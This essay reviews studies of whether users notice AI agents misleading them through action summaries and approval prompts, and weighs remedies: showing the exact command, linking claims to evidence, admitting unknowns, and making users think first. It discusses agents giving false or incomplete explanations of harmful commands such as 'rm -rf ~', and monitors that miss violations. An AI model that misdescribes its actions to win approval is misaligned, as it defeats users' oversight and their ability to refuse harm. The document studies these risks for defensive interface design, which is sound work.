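In *Are You Sure?*, Li and colleagues measured how often people notice when an agent is actively misleading them. Each of the 303 participants worked with agents on three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

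| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A constant reminder beside the agent's answers | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted suspicious output until the user acknowledged it | 25.0% |

Among people who saw only the opening notice, 2.7% could also say what was wrong. The alerts worked best, but most people missed the deception even when an alert had just interrupted them. The paper gives two sets of group sizes (101, 103 and 99 people in the text, but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables), so it is hard to judge how precise these rates are.

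The alerts helped much more when the output was easy to check. Compared with the opening notice, they raised the share who noticed from 6.3% to 40% in a cover-letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in a web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% in trip planning and from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. The last two tasks required more detailed checking, which fits the idea that an interruption is of little use when the user can't easily find out whether it is justified.

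Technical professionals noticed slightly less often than other users with each of the three warnings (6.8% against 9.6%, 18.4% against 21.5%, and 22.2% against 26.5%). Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's work but trust its process. The gaps are too small for me to conclude that expertise makes people worse at this, but there is no sign that it protects them. People who felt sure that they could spot problems with AI also noticed no more often than the rest.

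Some participants trusted the agent more because of the warnings. One professional who had missed the deception said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The contract summaries in the University of Georgia studies also raised trust.

None of these tasks ended in an approval prompt, and a participant could have felt uneasy without mentioning it. The percentages therefore don't predict how many users would refuse a harmful action when its explanation is false.

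### Showing the exact action beside the summary

The simplest remedy is to keep the real tool call on the screen, so that users can at least check the summary against it. Hossain and colleagues make this one of their four design principles. The tool call takes up little space, and the software already has the information.

Its value depends on whether the user can see the contradiction. "Deletes the leftover ~ folder" and `rm -rf ~` seem to agree perfectly unless she knows what the tilde means. If the software expands it, the prompt can show this instead:

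> Agent's description: Deletes the leftover ~ folder
>
> Folder to delete: /home/anna (your home folder)

The error is now much easier to see, so "exact" should mean the final target, recipient or amount as well as the literal text of the command.

People can miss even an obvious conflict. The participant with the shopping cart had the true contents in the browser but believed the log, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was in plain view. Hossain and colleagues tested an interface that showed the exact action beside a consequence statement, but the statement was never false, so their results can't be used to estimate how often people would notice a mismatch.

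Software could compare the two lines and withhold a description that doesn't match. This would save the user some work, but only where a program can establish the facts, and in those cases the program might as well write the explanation itself.

### Linking each claim to its source

A claim such as "built from raw invoice rows" is easier to check if the user can click it to see the step where the agent selected those rows. Hossain and colleagues argue that an explanation helps users only if they can verify it with little effort, and is otherwise a bare assertion.

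The evidence for links is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people caught errors faster with linked claims, but didn't catch more of them. Their second study compared three designs. Participants recognised 65% of wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, 52% with a summary whose phrases opened the relevant screenshots, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The tasks differed between designs and only 12 people took part, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

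People can also treat the presence of evidence on the screen as a reason not to read it. Some participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that it came with supporting evidence. Others opened one of several screenshots and missed the problem in the next. Users may similarly take a row of links beside an explanation as proof that somebody has checked it.

The source must also be independent of the agent making the claim. If the agent's description links to its own notes, the link only shows that the agent was consistent. Records from a logging system that the agent can't alter are much stronger evidence, but most product teams would have to build that system.

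Links also can't show what an explanation leaves out. One participant complained that citations only let people check the path the agent had taken, not the sources it had ignored. In the meeting example, a user could follow a link to confirm that the agent is cancelling Thursday's meeting, but the link wouldn't tell them about the forty emails.

### Stating what is unknown

For omissions, the natural remedy is to have the explanation admit its gaps. A prompt for an unfamiliar script could say:

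> Runs setup.py. The script's effects are unknown. It can change or delete any file in your account.

Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked this kind of information. One preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other designs suggested confidence when "there really wasn't any" reason for it. Participants also caught the highest share of wrong answers with the list, but they took about nine minutes per answer, compared with six and a half with each of the other two designs. (They were thinking aloud, which adds time.) When the researchers built the list into their final interface, people caught no more wrong answers than before.

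Bansal and colleagues tried something similar, which they called adaptive explanations. When the AI was confident, it explained only its own answer, and when it wasn't, it also explained the main alternative. People agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases, as intended. But their overall accuracy didn't reliably improve, because doubting a wrong answer helps only if the person can then find the right one.

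An agent's user often has an easier job, because she can refuse without knowing what the agent should have done. But she may refuse too much, or stop reading after seeing "unknown" many times. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with the missing evidence spelled out, instead of blocking them automatically. That seems sensible if such cases are rare, but they wouldn't be rare if earlier steps were poorly recorded.

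Software also has to detect a gap or error in its explanation before it can report it. A monitor that misses a link between two files will write an explanation that looks complete, and an agent that misreads a tilde in a command won't flag its reading as uncertain.

### Making users think first

A designer can also try to change how people read. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt quick judgements and prompt people to reason. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations.

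Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others met one of three obstacles:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to make their own choice first, and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better without help.

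The designs had other drawbacks. People gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more than people who don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions, so part of the benefit may have come from general caution.

An approval prompt could borrow the second design by showing the command, asking what the user expects it to do, and only then revealing the explanation. A developer who typed "deletes the temporary folder" and then read "deletes your home folder" would have good reason to stop. A user who can't read commands needs the explanation most, but she can't make a prediction, so she has no judgement of her own to compare with a false explanation.

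A fixed wait is simpler but quickly becomes intolerable. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts would take 100 minutes of a working day.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents ask "reasoning probes" at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For `rm -rf ~`, an honest answer would be "that ~ is the leftover folder", which is the claim the user needs to check. A reason given before approval would also leave a record that a company could review later.

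Their position paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show whether users would answer thoughtfully or type "ok" and continue. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike interfaces that reduce overreliance. I think a probe is plausible for a few irreversible actions a week, especially if the software has already detected something odd, but not for routine commands.

### The missing experiment

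Hossain and colleagues call the consequence summary "a new point of trust" and say researchers should next show participants deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how many the participants catch.

As in a test of wording alone, each person would see one harmful action among many routine ones. The routine actions would have true explanations, to give people reason to trust them. Depending on the group, the harmful action would come with a true explanation, a false one, an incomplete one or just the command. Experimenters would need the command-only group to tell whether a false explanation is worse than none. Everyone should also judge some unusual but harmless actions, to reveal any change in bias.

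The main measure would be how many people refuse the harmful action. The researchers should also ask participants what was wrong with the action, since some will refuse for unrelated reasons, and record who opened the evidence. They could vary how easy the falsehood is to detect, from a visible mismatch with the folder's path to an error people could find only by reading the script's code. Afterwards, they would have to tell participants about the deception. To detect a rise in unsafe approvals from 55% with the command alone to 65% with a false explanation, they would need about 370 people per version, or roughly 1,500 in all.

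Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors to test a company's own reviewers and comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use for performance reviews.

The result would help designers decide how accurate explanations need to be. Let $a$ be the unsafe approval rate with a bare prompt, $b$ the rate with a true explanation and $f$ the rate with a false one. If a share $e$ of harmful actions come with a false explanation, explanations reduce unsafe approvals overall only when

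$$e < \frac{a-b}{f-b}$$

Nobody has measured $f$. Suppose that $a$ is 55% and $b$ is 24%, as in the Ledger experiment, and that users approve 95% of harmful actions with false explanations. Explanations would then help as long as fewer than about 44% of harmful actions had false ones. The monitor behind the Ledger failed to flag about 11% of violations in its test, which would be well under that threshold.

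But $e$ is the error rate among harmful actions only, and an agent's errors may be concentrated there. For example, an agent might take 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and misdescribe eight of those 10 because it has misunderstood what they do. If its other descriptions are all correct, 99.2% of its explanations are true. Users would still approve about 81% of the harmful actions, compared with 55% if they had seen no explanation.
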